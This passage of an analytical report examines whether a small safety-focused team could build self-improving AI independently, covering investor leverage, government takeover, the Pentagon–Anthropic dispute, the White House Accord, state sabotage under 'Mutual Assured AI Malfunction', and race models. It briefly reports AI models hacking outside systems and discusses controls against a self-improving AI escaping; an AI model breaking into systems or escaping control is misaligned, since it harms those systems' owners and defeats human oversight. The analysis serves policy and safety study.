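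Sutskever and Levy still lead SSI, and it has kept its promise not to ship products. In August 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that a first release might be near (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*). Of the groups here, SSI is closest to Yudkowsky and his colleagues' plan, but it is the hardest to assess because outsiders have seen neither its AI nor its safety work.

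### The self-improvement companies of 2026

The newest entrants say openly that they aim to build self-improving AI. Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive, launched publicly in May 2026 and calls AI that improves itself the "fastest path to superintelligence". The Decoder reported that Google's venture capital arm led its $650 million funding round and that the company was valued at $4.65 billion. Recursive says on its home page that it has a team of just over 25 people and promises to prioritize safety "throughout".

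Clune, one of its founders, writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he shares the worry about self-improving AI and has lost sleep over the dangers for more than a decade. His first reason for working on it is that superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, and he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He also considers self-improving AI inevitable, so he thinks people who care about safety should help build it. Finally, he argues that the same methods can make AI safer, and cites his earlier work on systems that automatically search for a model's surprising abilities and failures.

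The argument from inevitability has had a gap since at least 2001. Even if someone is certain to build self-improving AI, adding one more company does not necessarily improve the outcome. That depends on whether the company changes who gets there first, or how carefully they do it, enough to make up for any speed it adds to the race. Clune does not discuss whether Recursive might speed up the others. He promises to expand the safety work as the technology becomes more powerful, but he does not name anything that would make the company stop. Shulman regarded the possibility of stopping as one of the main reasons for having a careful team.

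Recursive's first results appeared in June 2026, in its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks that the gain is real and not a trick or a lucky run, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. The company tested it on three bounded tasks:

| Task | Previous best | Recursive's system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the best small language model in five minutes on one chip (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% lower |
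| Train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds | 2.8% less time |
| Speed up 235 pieces of chip code (1.0 is the estimated limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% of the remaining gap closed |

In the five-minute contest, the earlier record belonged to a public effort in which dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents worked together. Before comparing results, Recursive removed some minor cheats from the public group's solution and averaged ten runs of it. Recursive's system still ended up slightly ahead, at 0.9344, when it started from a deliberately basic program instead of an optimised one. Recursive concedes that this may not be independent discovery, because the AI models inside its system may already have been trained on the published tricks. The winning programs combined many small changes rather than relying on one big idea, which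 again looks more like Hanson's picture of progress than Yudkowsky's.

It is impressive for 25 people, but it does not put them near the front. Prime Intellect, which ran the largest public experiment on a similar speed contest, with 153 runs across 18 models, says in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that it has no strong conviction that such methods would carry over to real model training. AI agents do much worse on broader tests. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) gave 13 frontier models 45 tasks from across AI research and scored how far each got from a working baseline towards a perfect result. The best model covered 29.7% of that distance on average, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks.

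In October Recursive released its first model, Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Its research system worked on the training data, the training methods and the code that runs the model (Constantin, 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*). It also helped choose the design, which uses only 2.5 billion of the model's 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at each step. Recursive says people and agents built Flint from scratch in under four months. Flint is a more useful demonstration than a contest record because a working model has many parts that have to fit together. However, people were still involved, and Flint is far smaller than a frontier model.

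Mirendil, by contrast, objects that a few rich labs control access to self-improving AI. It does not see the technology itself as the problem, and wants to give it to as many independent laboratories as possible. Two of its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic, the lab best known for caution, in January 2026. By June the company had about twenty researchers, $200 million in first funding and a valuation of $1 billion, according to Wright (2026), in *Don’t Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil*. Its plan is close to the opposite of having a careful group win and keep the technology away from careless ones.

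### How outside money gets its hold

Independent groups usually begin to lose their independence when they need compute. OpenAI raised roughly $135 million from donors, which would not cover one of today's large training runs at rental prices. A team that wants to work at this scale has to find investors, and the most willing are often the companies that sell computing.

In July, Recursive agreed to a multi-year deal with Amazon's cloud business worth $410 million, or 63% of the money from its funding round (Amazon, 2026). An Amazon executive explained the attraction by saying that self-improving AI "creates a compounding demand for compute". If he's right, a company that succeeds at self-improvement will need its suppliers more each year. Thinking Machines, another company founded by a former OpenAI executive, took a significant investment from Nvidia in March and planned to install at least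 a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026).

The same few investors have stakes in almost all the companies in the race. Nvidia has put money into SSI, Recursive, Mirendil and Thinking Machines. Alphabet owns DeepMind outright and has stakes in Anthropic, SSI and, through its venture arm, Recursive. A new company can therefore be run independently of its rivals and still be partly owned by a rival's parent company.

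Such an investor can have influence without a vote, because it can decline to join the next funding round or give scarce chips to somebody else first. A team that has planned its research around having ten times more compute next year cannot easily ignore this, and since everybody knows it, the investor may never have to make a threat.

Revenue also brings obligations to customers. OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users by the time of the Nvidia plan, and it must keep its service running and improving or they will go elsewhere. SSI has avoided these obligations by having no customers, but this makes it more dependent on investors.

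Losing staff is the last part of the mechanism, and perhaps the part a small team can do least to prevent. A rival can hire a company's people instead of buying the company. SSI lost its chief executive to Meta even though he was a founder with a stake in a company worth $32 billion. Mirendil, with twenty researchers, advertises starting salaries of up to $500,000. A charity that pays much less can keep people who believe in its mission, as MIRI did for years, but some will leave when they think the mission is going badly, and take what they know with them.

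MIRI is the only group here that has stayed fully independent for about 25 years. It lived on donations and never needed large computers, because it never got as far as building the system. If Byrnes is right that there is a cheap route to superintelligence, a team taking that route could stay independent in the same way, but the other groups here all took the expensive route.

### Founders who kept control

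Investors do not always end up in charge, and most of the founders who wanted to stay in charge have done so. Musk tried and failed to take control of OpenAI in 2017, and in February 2025 its board rejected his $97.4 billion offer for the non-profit's assets. The Amodeis still run Anthropic. Having Amazon and Google as competing investors probably helps, because neither can cut the company off without leaving it to the other. Sutskever turned down Meta. Hassabis gave up ownership but kept his job for twelve years.

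But a founder can stay in charge and still lose the freedom to stop when the work becomes too dangerous, which is what makes independence valuable to a careful team. Anthropic's recent six-week delay is the best evidence that some of this freedom survives, since it began in the month the company listed its shares. But a stop of several years, which Lifland thinks safety may require, would use up the company's money and drive away its staff long before it ended.

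The founders have also changed their minds, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI's leaders abandoned the idea of a pure non-profit because they calculated what AGI would cost and decided that a group without billions of dollars would be irrelevant, not because an investor forced them to. Amodei and his colleagues reasoned similarly about releasing Claude. A takeover is therefore only part of the danger, because a group that badly wants to be first will also give up much of its independence voluntarily, through a series of sensible decisions.

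### Did each entrant bring in the next?

The links between these companies are well documented. Altman gave Google's purchase of DeepMind as his reason for starting OpenAI. People from OpenAI went on to found Anthropic, SSI and Thinking Machines, and people from Anthropic founded Mirendil. In nearly every case the founders thought the existing leader was untrustworthy, too commercial or too closed. So the claim that new entrants inspire others to enter seems right, at least for these companies. A careful team that took the lead should expect its critics, and some of its own employees, to start competitors.

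It is harder to establish whether this made AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky believed in 2017 that it had. As he understood it, Hassabis had been trying to get DeepMind far enough ahead that it would have time to be careful, until Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race" by backing OpenAI. Yudkowsky also wrote that when someone persuades one more rich person or government to start an AI project, the new project will by default not take alignment seriously enough, and that a failed attempt to create a good project may leave behind a worse competitor.

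The strongest evidence that a new entrant can speed up the race is Google's response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google treated the release as an emergency and merged its two AI laboratories within five months. It seems unlikely that Google would have moved as fast without a competitor. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back that year did not prevent the race.

On the other hand, Google already had competitors before OpenAI existed. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013 and wanted to buy DeepMind, and Chinese companies were hiring researchers too. Google's staff invented the Transformer. Chips were improving every year, and sooner or later somebody would have trained a very large model on a great deal of text. Without OpenAI, this might have happened a year later, or perhaps four. Nobody can observe a history without these companies, so any confident estimate of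 the delay is a guess. The cases are also few, and they can't be treated as separate trials because the same people and funders keep reappearing. Groups that tried and quietly ran out of money are mostly missing from the record.

Wei Dai traces the chain back one step further, to MIRI. He argues that MIRI should have foreseen that its plan to build a Friendly AI would draw in competitors, among them DeepMind and OpenAI. In his view the plan also left campaigners for a pause or a halt struggling for attention and money. His evidence is mostly about DeepMind. Besides the introduction to Thiel, he mentions that Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000.

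Steven Byrnes replied that Dai had run together two decisions. One was to try to build a Friendly AI. The other was to talk loudly about superintelligence, introduce people to one another and build a community around the subject. MIRI could have done either without the other, and everything in the story about Legg and Thiel belongs to the talking. Byrnes would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind because he expected MIRI to succeed and wanted to beat it. He guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to build nothing powerful at all, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach. Byrnes accepts that the publicity probably brought superintelligence closer, though it also helped to create the field of alignment, and he points out that Dai himself had urged MIRI in 2004 to do more to highlight the dangers. (He described his comment as about three quarters his honest opinion and one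 quarter devil's advocacy, and he was not around at the time.)

Altman has given some support to both of them. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know why he started his own company. His account makes MIRI's influence look large, as Dai says, and attributes it to ideas and introductions, as Byrnes says. In his 2015 email to Musk, Altman named Google as the competitor to beat and did not mention MIRI.

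Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument about DeepMind and OpenAI, but his distinction is not entirely clear, because MIRI's publicity was partly a way of carrying out its plan. Its 2011 strategy listed conferences, online writing and outreach as ways to gather the people and money it needed for research on Friendly AI. Any small team that wants to build superintelligence has to recruit researchers and raise money from donors or investors, and its most persuasive argument is that superintelligence is possible, enormously important and perhaps not far away. People who hear this argument but do not trust the team may decide to build superintelligence themselves.

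A team that recruits quietly can still attract attention. SSI has published almost nothing, but it is famous because its founder was famous and it raised billions. A group of thirty unknown people could probably enter today without being noticed, since so many companies are already racing, but it would start to inspire others once it had a result worth copying.

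## Would a government take the project over, or stop it?

A government can take over a project that needs nothing from it, unlike investors, who gain influence over a group because it needs their money. In the early 2010s Brian Tomasik, who writes on ethics and the long-term future, argued in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* that powerful militaries would have to be "very naive" to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. He thought the US military, if it was not already secretly ahead, would at some point confiscate the project from a company such as Google.

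### Tomasik's argument

Tomasik argues that very capable AI threatens national security whoever builds it, so a state that sees the threat will want to control the AI, and no private developer can resist an army. This assumes that the state notices the project before it is finished, that officials understand what it is, and that they have legal authority to act or will act without it.

He named three ways a private project might escape. AI might take off before anyone realised what was coming. The developers might stay hidden for long enough, though he expected better surveillance to make this harder. Or they might move to a country where nobody could take them over, though he thought the rest of the world might not allow such a haven.

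A state could also shut the project down instead of taking it over. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. The consensus was that the military would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. By that reasoning, a state that finds a promising project has a motive to take it over and keep it running.

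Tomasik's first assumption looked doubtful when he wrote. One reader replied that most governments were still noticing the internet, and that probably nobody had the job of noticing a dangerous AI. This is much less true now. The US director of national intelligence chairs the White House's AI task force. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the Marine Corps University, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within about a decade and argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain it. However, one article does not establish government policy, and the speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk about the US Defense Department, calls the race to superintelligence "alien to our strategic thinking".

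Even a government that watches the project closely could run out of time to act if it expects steady progress. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan models an 18-month takeoff that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In this scenario, which is not a forecast, the AI takes about 15 months to get halfway along Gan's scale and three more to cover the other half.

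*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that current laws appear adequate for a government to take control, if officials take the technology seriously as a military matter. The courts might disagree. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. But in a fast takeoff, the state could get what it wanted within two months, before the company won its case.

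### From contracts to nationalisation

The mildest form of control is a contract, which a group can refuse if it doesn't want the business. The state pays for the technology and in return sets terms, such as vetting staff and guarding secrets. In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

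Compulsory testing and audit go further, because a developer cannot opt out. The United States had something like this only from October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the results of their safety tests, until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. Trump's own order of June 2026 only encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The framework that puts the order into practice is confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

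Neither approach fits self-improving AI very well. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would miss a team using the kind of method Byrnes expects, which needs little computation. Access before release would matter little because a project aiming at recursive self-improvement would never release its best system and would use it only to build the next one.

A third form of control is the power to direct production. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president decide who gets scarce materials and make companies fill government orders before all others. It doesn't change who owns the companies. Some proposals for a government AI project would use the act to send chips to a single government site.

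Full nationalisation would give the state the models, the computers and the right to set the project's goals. The staff would have to work for the government or leave. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes this possibility seriously and sets out seven safety features for it in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

A state may never need to go that far. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* points out that it is fairly easy for governments to monitor and steer a project informally, and that they can do more of this as AGI seems closer. If so, the founders would keep their titles while officials sat in on more and more of their decisions, and there may be no clear moment when the government took over.

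### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known forecast of a takeover came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He suggested that the labs might work with the Pentagon much as large defence contractors do, and thought the project could happen without literal nationalisation.

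His model was the Manhattan Project, which began in earnest once most of the relevant scientists believed that a bomb was within reach. He expected a similar consensus to form gradually among AI researchers, executives and officials. He also expected a first "genuinely terrifying" demonstration along the way, such as an AI that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems by itself. After that, the government would treat AI as a decisive military technology.

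Part of what Aschenbrenner predicted has happened. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But Washington let the industry regulate itself in response to what *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and a worse incident could still prove him right. So far, though, the government has become a large customer of the labs and has not tried to merge or run them.

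*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that the need for state control depends on what kind of technology AGI is. If AGI is one secret device, a state has to control whoever makes it. If it is more like "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of producers combine with their own tools and knowledge, the state can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. Most military technologies are like this. The reply also raises the question of which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing.

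That describes today's labs quite well, since they sell much the same models to soldiers and office workers. It is less reassuring for a small team that has found a cheap route to superintelligence. Its project would have one hard step that only a few dozen people knew how to do, so the comparison with the bomb would fit it much better than it fits Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The White House Accord

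On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei, who also signed, told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

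The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the task force on December 3. Stan (2026) lists what they agreed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

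This is a partnership with a small amount of restraint. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast a lab may go. Gan's model suggests that the lack of a speed limit matters more than the lack of penalties. In the model, racing labs that spend 5% of their compute on safety have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe during takeoff. If every lab spent 25% on safety but kept racing, the chance would fall only to about 54%. If they all followed a common limit on capability research, it would fall to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a worked example, so only the comparison is informative. That comparison depends on Gan's guess about how much safety researchers learn in each extra month.

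None of the commitments directly addresses self-improvement. The closest, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is a promise of controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Such controls might catch a self-improving AI that tried to escape, but they would not stop a company from building one. The accord vaguely mentions future laws or regulations, so stricter rules remain possible.

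It also leaves out the smaller companies. Safe Superintelligence, Recursive and Mirendil did not sign, although two of them say they want to build self-improving AI. For now, a small team in the United States faces less government supervision than a frontier lab. This could change quickly if a team produced something alarming. If that team had no relationship with the task force, nobody in government would know it or have a reason to speak up for it.

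### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was much less accommodating earlier in the year. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept that language.

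Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take away Anthropic's control over how its software is used. Anthropic confirmed the threat in a public statement and said officials had also threatened to remove it from the Pentagon's systems and to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before applied to an American company.

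Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the designation covered only work done directly under the department's contracts. But Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Anthropic says the designation alone has cost it billions of dollars.

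Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and the courts have split over the designations. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The judge also blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

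This dispute is the closest any American lab has come to a takeover, but it was over how the military could use a finished product. The department did not ask to direct Anthropic's research or own its models. Officials wanted fewer limits on the AI, so they were not trying to restrain it either.

The worry for a careful small team is that a government could press it to be less cautious. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's majority, which took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. A careful team is supposed to be willing to stop, and a defence ministry could regard that willingness as a defect in a supplier.

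Anthropic could afford to lose a lot of business while it spent most of a year in court, and it still sells to millions of other customers. It signed the accord four days after losing its appeal. A team of thirty with one product and no customers would have far fewer resources to draw on.

### Would a takeover be so bad?

Tomasik's readers disagreed about whether the world should fear a government takeover. One preferred it to a "Wild West" of private groups, because two governments that deal with each other repeatedly might negotiate, while dozens of companies that each fear being overtaken probably could not. Another expected an existing branch of government to build the AI for its own narrow purposes, such as making a superweapon, spying on an enemy's leader or putting down a revolution. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* says that government control could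 greatly reduce the number of groups able to build an AI capable of taking over, but could also concentrate power in dangerous hands and make the race between countries more hostile.

A government takeover would defeat the purpose of the small team. Officials would choose the AI's goals and decide when it was safe to use, and the team's years of work would have strengthened whichever government was in office. The exception is the fully autonomous Friendly AI that Yudkowsky first wanted, which would not have obeyed a new owner. MIRI's later "task AI" would do what its operators told it, so whoever seized it could use it.

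The team's best protection may be that much of its knowledge is in its members' heads. Even if a state confiscated their computers, it could not easily make them do good research against their will. Employees can have a lot of power for this reason. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman, and he was reinstated within days. But the team would lose this protection once it had built a self-improving AI, because the AI could continue the research without them.

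### Sabotage by rival states

Even if the team's own government leaves it alone, a foreign government might interfere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts such interference. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

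They expect states to fear an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A country that started this process would endanger every other country if it lost control of the AI, and might soon be able to dominate them if it kept control. Its rivals would therefore have a strong reason to disable the project first, and once every state understands this, none should dare to try.

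Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. Spying on the developers' messages, devices and offices.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing models, corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

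They think defence would be extremely difficult. Building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They object to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for the same reason. Satellites would spot a huge compound in the desert, and China would not wait for the project to succeed.

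Critics doubt that a rival would know when to strike, because AI takes over research gradually and, unlike a missile launch, gives other countries no obvious point at which to act. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because no country could verify that the others were complying, but their own proposal needs much of the same information. They would get it by spying, which doesn't require anyone's consent. But a spy who is wrong about how far a project has got may provoke an unnecessary attack or fail to prevent the outcome everyone feared.

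An attack might also achieve little. If it destroys a data centre but copies of the model and the methods survive elsewhere, the developer can start again and the attacker has to keep attacking. Strikes on the territory of a nuclear power could start a much larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the danger of escalation. To reduce it, they propose preparing cyberattacks that make bombing unnecessary, placing data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

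It is hard to tell from events whether the theory is correct. OpenAI has announced a date by which it wants an automated researcher, and Anthropic publishes how much of its research Claude leads, so both should be targets if the theory is right. Neither has been openly attacked, but this is only weak evidence against the theory because the first two steps on the escalation ladder are meant to be secret.

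### A group without a state

Deterrence between states depends partly on how the victim could retaliate. A country that attacked an American lab would have to consider the American response. Attacking a group with no government behind it would be much less risky, and the attacker would probably not need to go beyond the second rung. Even a team based in the United States would have this problem if its government did not know it existed or disapproved of its work.

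The team might never find out that its project had been sabotaged. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. A small team whose model turned out badly would look for its own mistake first. Tampering with the data or the model to slow the work down may also change the goals the AI ends up with, which would be worse than a failed run for a team that cares about safety. The team would then be checking a system that no longer matched its design.

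Hendrycks and colleagues also treat states differently from "rogue actors" such as terrorists and small pariah states. They want to deter states, but they want to keep rogue actors from getting dangerous AI at all, by tracking chips and guarding models. A private team that secretly builds a system capable of overpowering every country would have trouble persuading anyone that it wasn't a rogue actor, whatever its intentions. If the team planned a pivotal act, governments would be right to see it as a threat.

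### Can thirty people keep a secret from a state?

A team that depends on a cheap method has to keep it secret, and intelligence agencies are the hardest to keep it from. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a spy needs only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to monitor AI work at most companies. Agencies can also bribe or blackmail an employee.

A small group can keep its work secret more easily. By the author's calculation, if each person who knows the secret has a 0.5% chance of giving it away in any year, willingly or not, thirty people have about a 53% chance of a leak over five years. Over two years, the chance is about 10% for ten people and 99% for five hundred people at a lab. The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent, although one break-in to a shared computer would expose the whole team at once. Still, it shows why a few people who finish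 quickly have an advantage over a large company, and why they lose most of that advantage if the work takes too long.

In most other ways a small team is worse off. It cannot use government records for background checks, and it has no agency to warn it if a foreign intelligence service takes an interest. Time its members spend on security is taken from research that is already far slower than the labs'. They could work on machines with no internet connection, but then they could not rent AI agents from the labs, which would slow them further.

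States are the organisations best able to defend against another state's spies. If a team asked its own government for protection, it would have to explain what needed protecting, which would give the government a strong reason to take the project over. Without that protection, the team would face foreign intelligence services alone. There seems to be no way to avoid this choice completely, although a team might delay it by staying obscure.

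### What a government might miss

The group's best hope of staying independent is that nobody in power notices the project. Governments have been slow to make rules for AI, and a fast takeoff could begin and end between two meetings of a government task force. Nearly eight months separate the June executive order from the date by which the accord's signatories promise to have minimum internal standards. In less time than that, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's measured research to leading a quarter of it.

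The same government moved quickly against Anthropic. Hegseth gave the company a three-day ultimatum and signed the designation less than a week after it refused. The government took months to agree on safety standards, but only days to punish a supplier that officials already knew and were angry with. Its slowness will therefore protect a team only while officials don't know about the team.

A group can stay unknown only if its method needs few chips. Satellites can find a large data centre, and a company that buys a hundred thousand chips leaves many invoices. The bill for the handful of chips that Byrnes's method might need would look like any other start-up's. One of Tomasik's readers made the same point about treaties, which would need surveillance good enough to find a few programmers in a few rooms. Tomasik agreed that this was a real problem and that checking compliance would be much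 harder than with nuclear weapons. Officials would have to find the people instead of the machines, so thirty unknown researchers have a better chance of escaping notice than a company led by somebody as famous as Sutskever.

But projects that are hard to find may make the world more dangerous for everyone else. The economist James Miller replied to Tomasik with imagined presidential briefings from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, the Chinese programme consists of twenty software engineers, and American spies have little hope of infiltrating it. The president sees no way for either side to monitor the other and orders the American team to hurry. In another, spies learn that China is about to switch on its AI but cannot find out where, so the president decides to destroy the whole country. These stories were written to make a point, and the second is extreme. But they illustrate a weakness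 in any plan that depends on hiding, because a government that suspects a secret project and cannot locate it may race harder or attack a target much larger than the project itself.

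## Does one more careful competitor make the race safer?

A company may hurry if it learns of a new competitor, and a government may race harder if it suspects a secret project. A careful team could therefore make AI more dangerous even if it never builds a dangerous system. It has to weigh this harm against the good it would do by winning.

### A simple account of entry

The following calculation is this report's own. A careful entrant reduces the risk directly only if it wins, because otherwise the world gets somebody else's AI. The expected benefit is the entrant's chance of winning multiplied by the difference between its rivals' risk of causing a catastrophe and its own. The expected harm is whatever the extra competition adds to the rivals' risk.

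Suppose the risk is 50% if a rival wins and 20% if the careful team wins, and the careful team has a 1% chance of winning. Its entry lowers the overall risk by 1% of 30 percentage points, or 0.3 points. But if the rivals respond by skipping a few weeks of testing and their risk rises to 51%, the overall risk is about 50.7%, higher than the 50% it would have been without the careful team.

The more the rivals react, the better the team's odds of winning have to be. If the rivals' risk rises by one percentage point, the team needs a 3.2% chance of winning to break even, and if it rises by five points, the team needs about 14%. A team whose research is a couple of hundred times slower than a lab's has a far lower chance than either, unless it has found a method that needs few resources and that the labs have missed.

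The benefit also depends on who would have won otherwise. Many safety-minded researchers already work at the more careful labs, so a careful team will probably recruit there. If the team mostly wins in place of a lab with a 30% risk, its 1% chance of winning lowers the overall risk by only 0.1 percentage points. The lab that lost those researchers may also become less careful.

The harm from adding a competitor is much harder to estimate. The history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that new entrants speed up the race, but doesn't show by how much. Several researchers have used game theory to work out how competition affects how careful developers are.

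### How a close race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on its model. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

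Unlike a charity, teams also care who wins. A team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the model's measure of enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.3. Overtaking is worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up. Staying behind is worth only 0.1, because the leader succeeds half the time and the runner-up values that success at 0.2. The runner-up would therefore overtake, so the leader has to cut its precautions to stay in front.

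This stops when the leader's safety falls to 0.25. The runner-up would then have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to overtake, and overtaking and staying behind would each be worth 0.05. In general, overtaking a leader with safety *s* and lead Δ is worth *s* − Δ and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the runner-up gives up once *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

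In this example the winner causes a disaster 75% of the time, although nobody in the race wants one. The winner would need a lead of 0.8 to be completely safe.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(*n* + 1), so adding teams tends to bring the top two closer together. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ and the enmity are both 0.8.

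| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 77% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 84% | 83% |

Extra teams can raise the risk in every column, but they can also lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. With a maximum capability of 1, where skill matters less, the same change raises the chance from 56% to 72%.

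More surprisingly, the race is always safest when competitors don't know where any of them stand. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions sharply, while one that doesn't know anyone's position gains less from cutting them.

A small team's capability is not drawn at random from the same range as the frontier labs', so these averages probably overstate the harm it would do. When capabilities are public, only the gap between the best two teams matters, so a team in tenth place has no effect. But a team with a real chance of winning can also threaten the leader, so its abilities to help and to do harm tend to grow together.

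### Three careful entrants

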